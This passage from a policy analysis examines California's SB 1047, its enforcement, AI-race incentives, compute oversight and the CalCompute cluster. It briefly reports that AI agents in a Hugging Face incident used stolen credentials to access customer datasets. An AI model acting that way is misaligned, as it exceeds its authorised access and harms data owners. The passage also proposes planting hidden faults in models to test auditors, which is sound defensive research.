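Bonta wants court orders to stop the alleged practices, the return of improperly obtained money, and any profits OpenAI made from the practices. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that he is also asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. They would be far higher if it counted every misleading statement or every person misled.

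OpenAI says it has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general. Spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit seems to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). As of mid-November, no court had ruled on the claims.

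SB 1047 would have made parts of this case easier if at least one of the models had been a covered model. The deception claim relies heavily on what OpenAI told the public, so it would be weaker against a company that had promised nothing. SB 1047 would have given the state a mandatory protocol to enforce and access to unredacted documents. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas in the actual investigation with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

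The percentage penalty might also have applied. The Associated Press reported that the agents used stolen credentials, and Xinhua cites Hugging Face's finding that they accessed five customer datasets. A court could well have called that harm to property or misappropriation. The state would still have had to prove that a violation of the bill caused the harm, and the exemption for evaluations would have ruled out the simplest argument, that OpenAI should not have been running such a dangerous model. OpenAI's point about other labs would also have had some legal weight, since the court could have compared its protocol with theirs.

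### Whether a possible lawsuit would have delayed a launch

In the earlier example, finishing the fine-tuning test would have delayed the launch by 15 days. Assume the model cost $200 million to train and the delay would cost $30 million in lost sales. The managers think an early release has a 2 percent chance of causing harm that leads to a successful lawsuit. Their expected penalty is 2 percent of $20 million, or $400,000. Even if they were certain to pay the full $20 million, they would still be $10 million better off launching on time.

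Damages would have mattered more, because the bill set no limit on them. A 2 percent chance of causing $500 million in damage has an expected cost of $10 million, which is still less than the cost of the delay. At $2 billion in damage, the expected cost is $40 million and waiting becomes cheaper, provided the company could pay and its managers estimated the risk honestly. Managers who have never seen such an accident may well put the risk at zero.

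An injunction could have forced the company to finish the test regardless of what the managers calculated. Injunctions were the bill's main way to correct neglect before anyone was hurt. But the attorney general would have needed a reason to sue before a lawsuit could reveal internal emails and test records. To stop this launch, the state would have needed a tip from an employee and then a judge's order, both within ten days.

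## What the bill did about competition between developers

The managers who shortened their test ten days before a launch did it because a competitor was about to release a similar model. A law is more likely to change such a decision if the competitor has to obey it too.

### A race between two developers

A simpler version of the earlier two-developer game, again with invented numbers, shows what a penalty would do. If both developers are careful with a new model, each gets 5. If only one is careful, it gets 1 and the fast one gets 7. If both are fast, each gets 3.

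As before, each company does better by being fast, whatever its rival does, and here the gain is 2. Both therefore end up with 3 when they could have had 5. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

An expected penalty above 2 reverses the choice, so a penalty of 10 is enough if the chance of detection is above 20 percent. At 30 percent, the expected penalty is 3, and the company does better by being careful in both cases.

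| What the company gets | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 5 | 1 |
| Fast, no penalty | 7 | 3 |
| Fast, expected penalty of 3 | 4 | 0 |

SB 1047's largest penalties usually applied only after harm, which would have weakened them as a deterrent because a company might never have to pay. If managers put the chance of paying at 2 percent, the penalty would have to be more than 50 times what the company gains by moving fast for the expected cost to outweigh that gain.

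Now suppose the law binds only one of the two companies. The covered company is careful and gets 1, while its rival is fast and gets 7. Without the law, both would have been fast and gotten 3 each, so the law leaves the covered company 2 worse off and its rival 4 better off. The covered company's added care may prevent an accident. But if most of the danger comes from whichever company leads, the law may have helped the careless one take the lead.

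*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) gives a fuller model, in which teams of differing ability each decide how much speed to give up for safety. The fastest team wins, and the less safety it kept, the more likely a disaster is. More teams and greater hostility between them can both increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. Surprisingly, the danger also grows when teams know more about each other's abilities. A team that knows a rival is close behind must cut safety to stay ahead, and it would have less reason to cut so far if it didn't know its rivals' abilities.

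The model is mathematical and uses no data from real companies, but it suggests two questions to ask about any rule that requires disclosure or brings in new competitors. SB 1047 does fairly well on disclosure, because the protocols it would have made public described safety practices more than developers' progress.

### The common ban on unreasonable risk

SB 1047 would have banned developers from releasing or internally using a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Of the bill's provisions, this one comes closest to the rule that would end the race in the example, because it would have applied to every developer of a covered model, including any that had fallen behind.

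The enrolled text of SB 1047 excluded from its definition of critical harm any harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere, but other covered models did not count as "elsewhere". If a competitor's covered model already gave instructions for making a nerve agent, a developer could not have used the common excuse that its own model added nothing. The same would have applied if the competitor's model was a large foreign one, because the definition of a covered model does not mention where training took place. A developer could still have pointed to a model below the bill's thresholds, so companies the bill did not cover could have lowered the standard for those it did.

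A company might also have defended an early release by arguing that waiting would lose the market to a less careful competitor. The bill left the courts to decide whether that made a risk "reasonable", which is a difficult moral question as well as a legal one. A judge who accepted the argument from one developer would have had trouble rejecting it from the next, and each developer would then have cited the other as its reason to hurry.

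The ban also would not have required any margin of safety above the minimum. If a model's risk was reasonable after 10 days of testing, a company that had planned 25 days could have stopped then.

### Comparison with rivals' protocols

The bill listed four factors relevant to reasonable care. The one that mattered most for a race was the comparison of a developer's protocol with those of its rivals, because no other clause in the bill made one company's legal position depend so directly on what its competitors did.

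The bill could have raised standards. Suppose three developers test their models for 60, 40 and 20 days. If the third developer's model causes harm, its lawyers will have to explain why it tested for half as long as the next company. Its managers can foresee this because all three must publish their protocols, so they have a reason to test for 40 days instead. Being careful would then have given a company some legal protection to offset the customers it lost.

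The same clause could also have led every company to settle on a low level of testing. The company that tests for 60 days could cut back to 45 and still be superior. If the two slower companies respond to the third one's early launches by dropping to 20 days, all three protocols become comparable and none is inferior, although total testing has fallen from 120 days to 60. The companies don't need to meet or make an agreement, since each can read the others' protocols.

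The frameworks that companies had published by late 2025 were thin, which suggests that safety protocols under the bill would have started at a low standard, so a company could have matched its typical competitor with a poor protocol.

Two other parts of the bill would have limited the decline. It made the comparison with other companies relevant but not conclusive, and it required every protocol to specify protections that amounted to reasonable care, whatever other companies did. American courts have also long been willing to find a whole industry careless. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals court held a tugboat company responsible for cargo lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios, although few of its competitors supplied them. But a judge can more easily understand why a tug needs a radio than why a developer should test for a danger that nobody has yet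 seen.

The comparison would have given the least guidance about the leading developer. A developer whose model is well ahead of all others has no "comparably powerful" model for comparison, and its model may be the one with new and unfamiliar dangers. The clause also was not limited to American developers, so a defendant could have pointed to a foreign company with a worse protocol.

Under the California Legislature's April 2024 text of the bill, a developer could exempt a model from most duties if it could reasonably rule out hazardous capabilities. The exemption was unreasonable if the developer overlooked a foreseeable risk, and a risk counted as foreseeable once any other developer of a comparable model had identified it. This rule could only have raised standards, because developers would have had to consider risks that others found and could not have used another company's ignorance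 as an excuse. Later versions of the bill dropped both the exemption and the rule.

### Customer checks at computing clusters

Section 22604 put duties on businesses that rent out computing power. The bill defined a "computing cluster" as a set of networked machines that could be used to train AI and had a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. That is roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, counted at the precision often used for training. A cluster at that minimum would take about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations at full theoretical speed. Real training runs reach perhaps 40 percent of that speed, so the same work would take about 29 days.

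When a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, the operator had to:

- record who the customer was, how it paid and what it wanted the computing for
- assess whether it intended to train a covered model, and repeat the check before each further use on that scale
- log the internet addresses and times of access
- keep records of all this for seven years and give them to the attorney general on request
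- be able to shut down promptly any resources the customer was using to train or run models

These checks could have made the other rules harder to evade. A new company that secretly trained a covered model on rented computers would have left a record with its supplier. Developers who are more confident that the state can find everyone in the race have less reason to suspect that a hidden rival is cutting corners.

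The bill did not require the operator of a computing cluster to refuse a suspicious customer or report one to the state, so the attorney general would have had to know which operator to ask. It also required operators to be able to shut down a customer's machines but did not specify when they had to do so.

The size limit exempted clusters that were large enough to train a covered model. A cluster with a tenth of the defined speed, 10^19 operations per second, would reach 10^26 operations in about 116 days at full theoretical speed, or in about ten months at realistic speed. A customer could have trained a covered model there, and the operator would have had no duties. A customer could also have divided its work among several suppliers so that no single one saw enough to trigger a check.

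The duties on operators of computing clusters applied only when a customer used the machines. A developer that trained on its own cluster would have had no supplier to check it. The state would therefore have learned more about newcomers than about large companies with their own data centers.

### The deleted pricing rules

The enrolled bill has no section 22605. In the April draft, that section dealt with ordinary commercial competition. It would have required developers that sold access to a covered model, and anyone who operated a computing cluster, to publish a uniform price schedule. It would also have barred both from engaging in "unlawful discrimination or noncompetitive activity" in setting prices or deciding who got access. Cluster operators could still have offered free or cheaper computing to public bodies, universities and noncommercial researchers.

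The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection still listed these rules in its analysis for the June 18 hearing. The legislature amended the bill four more times before passing it, and the final version did not contain the rules. Their removal is the most likely explanation for the missing number.

The rules would have mattered most where a cloud company also had a stake in an AI developer. If the cloud company charged that developer 50 cents per 10^18 operations and everyone else 80 cents, a training run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations would cost the developer $75 million and an independent competitor $120 million. With one published price, both would pay the same.

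That might be fairer, but it would not obviously be safer. Cheaper access lets more companies into the race, and extra teams can increase the danger in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. On the other hand, a market with one or two dominant developers gives those companies a great deal of power. The section did not address this tradeoff. It would have protected competition, while the rest of the bill was meant to limit competition's harm to safety, and deleting it probably did little harm to the bill's main purpose.

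### Pace, coordination and antitrust law

The enrolled bill did not limit how fast a company could improve its models, how much computing it could use, or how soon one training run could follow another. The April draft came somewhat closer, because it would have prohibited a developer from starting to train a covered model while an unreasonable risk remained that someone, or the model itself, could use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause critical harm. The enrolled bill's ban applied only to release and to uses beyond training and evaluation, so a company could have kept training larger models while it worked out whether it could use them.

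The final bill also gave developers no antitrust protection if they agreed to slow down together. An agreement between competitors to delay their products can violate antitrust law. States can shield private agreements from federal antitrust law if they clearly authorize the conduct and actively supervise it, but SB 1047 did neither, and section 22608 expressly kept companies' other legal duties in place. If the two developers in the example had promised each other three more months of testing, they might have had to defend that agreement against an antitrust claim.

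Here too the April draft went further, giving a new state division two tasks that the final bill left out. The division would have set up confidential forums where developers could share their best methods of managing risk, within the limits of antitrust law. Companies could have used them to compare ways of isolating a dangerous model during a test, though probably not to agree on a release date. The division would also have monitored "the functioning of markets" for AI models.

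The two companies in the example could therefore have responded to each other's launch dates by cutting the same test from 25 days to 10, and the bill would have done little to prevent this. Both would have had to publish the cut as a material change, so a reader might have noticed safety margins shrinking across the industry, but neither company would have had to give competition as the reason. The bill would have required them to restore the test only if the shorter version fell below reasonable care or left an unreasonable risk. If a court had compared their protocols when considering a penalty, it would have found each comparable to the other.

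### Relocation, open models and China

Opponents of the bill also appealed to competition, arguing that California would burden its own companies and leave their rivals free. This corresponds to the example in which the covered company falls from 3 to 1.

Some opponents of the bill expected companies and engineers to leave the state. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, made this argument in a letter to Wiener in August 2024. Wiener replied that moving would not help, because the bill applied to any company that did business in California, wherever it was based. In the example, a covered company with a fast, uncovered rival gets 1 if it stays and 3 if it escapes the law, so it benefits from leaving if it loses less than 2 by doing so. A company that has to give up its Californian customers to escape would probably lose more than that.

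Wiblin adds that, under the stronger rules proposed in 2026, a developer couldn't move all its researchers out of California within months. That argument is weaker over a decade, since a company can open new offices elsewhere without moving anyone. He also expects companies to sue over such rules, partly by claiming that California is regulating beyond its borders. Wiener's reply depends on the state defeating that claim.

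Critics also feared that the bill would "squash the open-source AI community", as TIME put it. The committee's analysts answered that downloaded models would not contain a kill switch, since the shutdown duty covered only models that the developer controlled. But if anyone could cheaply strip a powerful model of its safeguards, the ban on unreasonable risk might have prevented its open release. That would have put companies that compete by giving their models away at a disadvantage. It may also have been the right result if the model could help people make weapons.

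The analysts called the requirements "not onerous" for American companies because they resembled procedures that the developers already claimed to follow. If every company was in fact following them, the bill would have added little burden and changed little. It would have mattered most for companies that claimed to follow such procedures but did not, and those companies would have had to slow down.

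The argument about China has become more serious since 2024. According to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*, the Chinese company Moonshot released a model in July 2026, Kimi K3, that still trailed the best American ones but was a sign that China might be catching up. The newsletter considers Chinese developers' safety practices much worse than those of American developers, and notes that Chinese developers tend to publish their models' weights. President Trump has cited competition from China as a reason to speed up AI development, and CalMatters reported that he called the demands for a slowdown a "conspiracy".

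The best reply is that Chinese developers are short of chips. In leaked comments to investors, Liang Wenfeng, the head of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said he needed 200,000 of Huawei's newest chips to train a leading model and could get only 16,000. He expected the shortage to last at least three years. If he is right, American companies could spend a few more weeks on testing without losing their lead. But the lead is less secure than it would be if Chinese developers could use only Huawei's chips. A White House official cited by Transformer said that Moonshot, another Chinese developer, trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia chips that were either smuggled into China or used remotely in Thailand.

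Some Chinese developers also train on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation. Nobody outside Kimi K3's developer knows how much of the model's ability came from this. To the extent that Chinese developers rely on distillation, an American company that delays a release also delays their progress, so it would lose less ground to them than the simple example suggests.

California would still have had no power over a developer in Beijing that sold nothing in the state, but these replies show that this gap in the law would have hurt American companies less than opponents feared, at least for a few years.

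### The companies' own calls to slow down

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). In the example, a company that is careful alone gets 1 when it could have 3, and Anthropic, though known for its caution, declined to accept that kind of result.

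SB 1047 would have allowed part of this change. If the pledge had been in Anthropic's protocol, the company could have amended the protocol and published the new version. But the protocol would still have had to provide for reasonable care, and the ban on unreasonable risk would have applied whether Anthropic was ahead of its competitors or behind them. Anthropic could have made only the caution beyond the bill's requirements depend on its lead.

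On July 28, employees of the leading companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It describes every company and country as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, counted 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace AI that automates AI research. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* points out that they wanted to prepare for future coordination and did not ask anyone to change pace yet. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* also notes that the letter does not call for a pause. Two days after the letter, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)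 described the companies as agreed that a slowdown might soon be necessary and that none of them could risk starting it.

By then, the federal government had already slowed individual companies. Fortune (2026) reported that access to two of Anthropic's models stopped for several weeks because of export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The danger of a particular model may justify such interventions. But stopping one company at a time lets its competitors gain ground while it waits, so they all still have the same reasons to hurry.

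In September, days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Pachocki wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to go on scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Amodei then published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", proposing outside evaluators inside every leading company, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries, as the news agency ANI reported. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. A company could take that step alone without falling far behind, but the steps that would slow development depended on everyone else.

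These statements are good evidence that people inside the companies feel pressure from rivals, since admitting it is embarrassing. They are weaker evidence of how much that pressure has reduced safety, because no one gave figures for tests shortened or safeguards dropped. The signers also have their own interests. A rule that slows everyone protects whoever is ahead when it begins, and a company that blames competition for its decisions has less to explain about its own management.

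Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic expects these figures to change if companies coordinate on pace. Regulators would need such information to enforce any limit. But the first measure also shows competitors how far ahead Anthropic is, and in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, that kind of knowledge makes the race more dangerous. Confidential reports to a regulator would avoid most of that problem, but the public would have to trust the regulator.

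### A limit on AI that builds AI

California's GovOps report proposes regulating the pace of AI development directly. The Governor of California describes a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Wiblin explains that companies would report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including the share they give to AI systems doing AI research, and that the state could cap that share if it judged the risk unacceptable.

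If a company used 40 of its 100 units of computing power for AI-led research, a 25 percent cap on such research would make it move 15 units to other work, such as serving customers. A competitor under the same cap would have to do the same, so neither would fall behind the other by complying. Under a fine, managers have to guess how likely they are to pay it, but regular reports would let the state detect a breach within months, without waiting for an accident.

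However, capping the share of AI-led research would not cap the amount. Under a 25% cap, the company could return to 40 units by expanding its total from 100 to 160. A competitor with 300 units could use 75 for AI-led research, so the largest company would keep its advantage. Lawmakers would also have to define AI research tightly enough that companies could not avoid the cap by relabeling the work.

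Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, favor something similar at the federal level. In their plan, the government would set thresholds at which automated research is likely to pose severe risks, and companies that crossed one would have incentives to shift resources to safer work. But in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they and their colleagues say they are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides, and they want any measure to avoid systematically disadvantaging the more cautious companies and countries. California can meet that condition among developers that do business in the state, but meeting it for the rest would require the federal government and probably other governments.

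The Frontier Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026, would let the national government suspend development or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would apply to more companies than a state law, but an emergency power to stop one dangerous model is different from a standing limit on how fast all developers proceed.

California's next law may not include the cap. When Becerra, the governor-elect, welcomed the GovOps report, he named its proposals on standards, verification, incident reporting and shutdown but, according to Wiblin, did not mention the cap.

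## The Board of Frontier Models and the CalCompute public cluster

A state that wants to write a good audit rule or cap a company's automated research needs computers for testing companies' claims and people who understand frontier models. SB 1047 would have created two public bodies to meet part of this need. The Board of Frontier Models would have approved the state's rules, and a consortium would have planned CalCompute, a public computing cluster, but neither could have given orders to developers.

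### From the Frontier Model Division to the Board

The Board replaced a more powerful body, the Frontier Model Division, which the bill's April 2024 draft would have placed in California's Department of Technology. The Division would have reviewed developers' yearly certifications, published summaries of its findings and advised the attorney general on possible violations. It would also have published anonymized incident reports so that developers could learn from each other's failures. It could have charged developers fees to cover its costs, but the legislature would still have had to release the money.

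The April draft required a developer without an exemption to "implement all covered guidance", including the Division's, before training a covered model. The enrolled bill only required developers to consider the state's guidance. If the Division had recommended a full test of whether fine-tuning removes a model's safeguards, the managers who shortened that test ten days before a launch would probably have broken the law under the April draft. Under the enrolled bill, they could have considered the recommendation, rejected it and argued that they had still taken reasonable care.

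The Division would also have described which AI events were likely to justify a state of emergency and what the governor could order in response. It would have appointed a committee to advise the governor on when to declare an emergency. The final bill has no similar provisions.

The Division's remaining work went to the Government Operations Agency, which would have written regulations and guidance, and to the Board, which would have had to approve them. A proposed ballot measure would go much further than either version of the bill. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office, it would create a commission that could revoke companies' annual certifications and, in limited circumstances, delay an expansion of a company's AI capabilities.

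| | Frontier Model Division (April 2024 draft) | Board of Frontier Models (final bill) | Commission (proposed ballot measure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Wrote guidance that developers had to implement | Approved or rejected the agency's regulations and guidance | Adopts its own regulations |
| Information from companies | Certifications and incident reports | None | Protection plans, investigations and audits |
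| Income | Fees from developers | None specified | Registration fees and annual assessments |
| Power to stop a model | None, but advised the governor on emergencies | None | Emergency orders against imminent catastrophic harm |

### Nine seats

The governor would have filled five of the Board's nine seats, subject to Senate confirmation. These would have gone to a member of the open-source community, a member of the AI industry, and one expert each in AI safety, the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Speaker of the Assembly would have chosen two academics with expertise in AI. The Senate Rules Committee would have chosen the last two members, for whom the enrolled bill set no qualifications.

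Members had to be free of outside influence, could not take instructions from anyone, and could not have a financial interest in any entity "subject to regulation by the board". The financial rule would have made the industry seat hard to fill, because most people at leading AI companies own shares in them. The governor could have picked a retired executive who had sold their shares, or someone from a small firm that builds products on another company's model. But the small firm would depend on the model's developer for its main supply, a conflict the rule might not have covered.

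The rule was also loosely worded. The Board regulated nobody directly, so a lawyer could have argued that no entity was subject to its regulation. A court would more likely have applied the ban to developers, auditors and the operators of large computing clusters. The bill also set no minimum size for a financial interest, so a strict reading might have disqualified a professor whose retirement fund held shares in Google.

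Members would have served for at most eight consecutive years, and whoever appointed them could have removed them at any time. This removal power was in tension with the rule against taking instructions, because it would have given the governor's appointees a reason to guess what the governor wanted. The bill did not say how many votes an approval needed. If a simple majority was enough, the governor's five appointees could have decided every question. The governor also appoints the secretary who runs the agency, and so would have had great influence over both the people who wrote the rules and most of those who approved them.

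### What a rejection would have done

The Board's only real power was to reject what the agency proposed, so its effect would have depended on the proposal. Suppose that in late 2026 the agency had proposed lowering the computing threshold from 10^26 operations to 5 × 10^25 because smaller models had become dangerous. The Board could have rejected that number but not substituted its own. If it had, the threshold would have stayed at 10^26, because the bill kept the original definition until the agency adopted a new one.

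Rejecting the agency's audit rules would have done more damage, because developers would still have had to hire auditors every year, but with no state rules on the auditors' independence. A Board that thought the rules too weak could have sent them back, but auditors would have faced even weaker requirements in the meantime.

The Board also could not license a developer, inspect its offices, read its unredacted protocol or stop a model. The incident reports and signed statements went to the attorney general, who did not have to share them. Yet the agency had to consider how much computing went into models identified as reasonably likely to cause critical harm, and the Board had to judge the result. Both might have relied on what companies chose to publish.

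### Capture, and the case for a small body

A regulator is captured when it comes to serve the industry it oversees. A company that wanted loose audit rules could have blocked a strict draft by persuading five board members rather than a whole agency, and few voters would have noticed.

The prospect of a job at an AI company could have biased Board members toward the industry, even without bribes. Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* compares the movement of outside experts into AI companies with the revolving door between regulators and the firms they police. Several well-known economists and philosophers had recently left universities for Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and Dean Ball, who had proposed regulating companies instead of models, had joined OpenAI. The median American professor of philosophy, political science or economics earns between $80,000 and $124,000, while an entry-level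 research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much. An academic on the Board might reasonably have expected such an offer. The bill set no waiting period before a member could accept one, though other state ethics laws might have.

But companies also have less reason to capture a weak body. The Division's guidance would have been binding, so a large company that influenced it could have obtained requirements that only large companies could afford to meet. Fist and colleagues warn against this kind of outcome and want AI policy to avoid any new regulatory apparatus likely to concentrate power in a few companies. A captured Board could mostly have kept things as they were. The Board would also have cost little, because the agency already existed.

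These are decent reasons for keeping the Board small, but they don't explain why it would have received so little information. Sending it confidential copies of the incident reports would have taken almost no effort, and its weapons and cybersecurity experts would have been well suited to read them.

Under the bill as written, the Board would not have revealed any of the six failures. It might have helped to correct some indirectly, for instance by approving strict rules on auditors' independence if the agency had proposed them. The Board could not have penalized anyone, although a court could have fined an auditor who deliberately broke a rule the Board had approved.

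SB 53 has no such board. By January 1, 2027, and annually after that, the Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature whether to change which models and developers the law covers, but updating those definitions requires another bill. An earlier version would have let the attorney general change the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but legislators removed that power, according to the *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)*.

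### A plan for a cluster, if the legislature paid for it

SB 1047 called for a consortium of 14 people to design CalCompute, but the bill would not have built the cluster. The consortium would have reported to the legislature through the Government Operations Agency by January 1, 2026. The agency's secretary would have chosen eight members, and the leaders of the Senate and the Assembly would have chosen three each. The members would have been technical experts and people from universities, national laboratories, labor organizations, public-interest groups and state departments.

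The report had to estimate what the cluster would cost, suggest who might pay, and recommend how to run it and how to choose its users. It also had to describe any proposed deals with technology companies. CalCompute had to include a "fully owned and hosted cloud platform" and the staff to operate it and train its users. The state could not have met that requirement just by renting machines from a cloud provider such as Amazon.

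The bill would have required the consortium to make reasonable efforts to place the cluster within the University of California, which could then have accepted private donations for it. The university is an obvious host because it has researchers and experience with large computers. But the bill did not bar AI developers from donating, so a company might have paid for the machines researchers used to test its products.

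The CalCompute section would have taken effect only if the legislature funded it in a budget. The governor's signature alone would not have created the consortium or led to its report.

### Which failure a public cluster addresses

The enrolled bill gives CalCompute two aims: research and innovation that benefit the public, and wider access to computing. Neither is about checking AI companies. The April draft came closer, because it gave the cluster a "primary focus" on research into the safe and secure deployment of large AI models and on equitable innovation. In the final version, "safe" is only one of four adjectives describing the AI that the cluster should advance.

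A public cluster would arguably still help with one of the six failures, the lack of anyone independent to check a company's claims. Outside evaluators need computing power to repeat a developer's tests or invent better ones. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that private owners hold nearly 80 percent of the world's AI computing power, and that academics depend on corporate partnerships for access, which shapes the questions they ask. Researchers who can use a public cluster do not have to stay on good terms with a company to keep working.

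METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack shows both the need for a public cluster and its limits. METR relied on credits and a model from OpenAI. With a public cluster, it might have used an openly available model for some of the work, provided that the model was good enough and OpenAI allowed its records to leave the company. But METR would still have needed OpenAI to provide the records and a copy of its own model to test, either voluntarily or under a legal duty.

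The argument about concentrated power is weaker. A public cluster would give some researchers and startups an alternative to the large cloud companies, and perhaps keep a few experts in public jobs. Whether it would noticeably weaken the leading developers depends on its size.

### What a thousand chips could do

The bill did not specify CalCompute's size, so this estimate assumes a cluster of 1,000 chips comparable to Nvidia's H100. Each chip can theoretically perform about 10^15 operations per second, and at 40 percent of that speed the cluster would perform 4 × 10^17 per second. It would need 2.5 × 10^8 seconds, or just under eight years, to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold for a covered model, and the model would be out of date by then.

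The cluster therefore could not have made California a competitor in frontier AI, or let anyone else become one. It also would not have reduced the pressure on the existing competitors.

Safety research often needs far less computing. As a rule of thumb, training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. The figures below assume that one project uses the whole cluster.

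| Project | Operations | Time on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune an open model with 70 billion parameters on 1 billion tokens, to see whether its safeguards survive | 4.2 × 10^20 | About 18 minutes |
| Train a model with 7 billion parameters from scratch on 2 trillion tokens | 8.4 × 10^22 | About two and a half days |
| Train 20 such models | 1.7 × 10^24 | About seven weeks |
| Train a model at the SB 1047 threshold | 10^26 | Just under eight years |

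Researchers could train 20 models, plant a hidden fault in ten of them, give all 20 to several auditing firms and count how many faults each firm found. Auditors badly need such an experiment, and the state would learn something about how reliable AI audits are. A company could run the same experiment, but it has less reason to publish an embarrassing result.

Such projects would have had to share the cluster with other users. If 200 projects had divided the cluster equally, each would have had five chips, and the 18-minute test would have taken about two and a half days. That is still practical, but training a model with 7 billion parameters would have taken 16 months. The bill left it to the consortium to recommend who could use the cluster, so safety researchers might have received a large share or almost none.

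Some years after the bill passed, researchers using CalCompute might therefore have found faults in open models and weaknesses in auditors' methods. They would have learned much less about closed models unless the developers cooperated. Their published findings would not have required any company to correct anything, or led to any penalty. But a published warning could have made it harder for a developer to tell a court that nobody had foreseen the danger.

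### Empire AI, the NAIRR pilot and other public money

New York has a similar project that began with funding. When Governor Kathy Hochul announced Empire AI in January 2024, she planned for more than $400 million, with up to $275 million from the state and the rest from private donors and the universities that would share the computing center. That funding let New York start with a smaller machine while it planned a bigger one, whereas SB 1047 called for a report before a budget.

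The National Science Foundation started the pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) the same month. Researchers apply for computer time and other resources that federal agencies and companies contribute. Sharing these resources is faster than building a cluster, but some contributors are AI developers, so researchers still depend on the industry. A federal task force estimated in 2023 that a full version would cost $2.6 billion over six years.

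Private donations also play a part in a newer federal program, the Genesis Mission, which uses AI to speed up scientific discovery. In October 2026 the company National Compute planned to donate $100 million in computing credits to the program, according to Antena 3's *O companie nouă donează Casei Albe 100 de milioane de dolari*, which relays a Politico report. Chip makers and cloud companies back National Compute. The credits may produce good science, but the program isn't meant to check AI companies.

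Two members of Congress drafted a bill in June 2026 that would fund expertise by authorizing $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates AI models. The center would also license outside auditors, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. SB 1047, by contrast, would have given its Board no budget of its own. But the federal draft would also block state laws on the development of AI models for three years, which might prevent California from strengthening its own laws.

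### CalCompute at the end of 2026

CalCompute was one of the first parts of SB 1047 to return. As amended in February 2025, SB 53 covered CalCompute and whistleblowers, and the California Legislature added the duties on developers later. The enacted law again creates a 14-member consortium, now with four academic and laboratory representatives, four technical experts, three labor representatives and three public-interest representatives. It moves the report's deadline to January 1, 2027, and again makes CalCompute depend on an appropriation.

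The state left CalCompute out of its budget in a May 2026 review, according to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources* (2026). The UC CalCompute Coalition, an advocacy group, was collecting nominations for the 14 seats but noted that nobody could fill them until the legislature provided funding.

An independent group that had been working with the Government Operations Agency then formed its own consortium, with the agency's approval. Researchers from seven California universities take part, as does Empire AI. The consortium's director, Daniel Romo, told StateScoop that it will report by January 1 on which institutions have computing power, who needs it and how they could share it. Legislators may find this useful, but the consortium's members were not appointed as SB 53 requires. The state never met the law's funding condition, so probably no one has a legal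 duty to deliver the official report.

Meanwhile, public bodies in California were buying from the companies. In June, Newsom announced a contract that gives state agencies Anthropic's Claude at half price. KQED's *Why California’s Universities Are Setting Up Their Own AI Data Centers* reported that the University of California announced a deal with OpenAI in November to give students ChatGPT. The university is also considering its own AI systems, and the community colleges want $21 million from the state next year for an independent network. These projects aim mainly to save money and protect data. If the university hosts CalCompute, it will be a customer of at least one company whose models its researchers are supposed to test.

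The GovOps report recommends a publicly owned and operated cluster on which independent researchers could test advanced models and look for security risks. This would return CalCompute to something like its purpose in the April 2024 draft. To pay for the cluster, the state would add a surcharge to the fees that developers pay their auditors. CalMatters reported that during his campaign, Governor-elect Becerra supported funding CalCompute.

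With a surcharge, CalCompute would not depend entirely on the general budget, but the surcharge might not raise much. If ten developers each paid $3 million a year for audits, a 10 percent surcharge would raise $3 million a year. At $30,000 per chip, that would buy 100 chips a year, with nothing left for electricity, buildings or staff, and a cluster of 1,000 would take ten years. The same $3 million would pay for seven inquiries on the scale of METR's, each with $400,000 of access to commercial models. If the surcharge is the only source of money, the state would do better to give researchers credits than to build a cluster, although they would be using the companies' machines again.

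The surcharge also makes careful auditing more expensive. Mandatory audits, which the GovOps report recommends, would prevent companies from avoiding the surcharge by skipping the audit, but a developer that bought a $1 million audit would still pay a third of the surcharge owed on a $3 million audit. A fee based on how much computing power each developer uses would raise money from the same companies without rewarding those that buy the cheapest audit.
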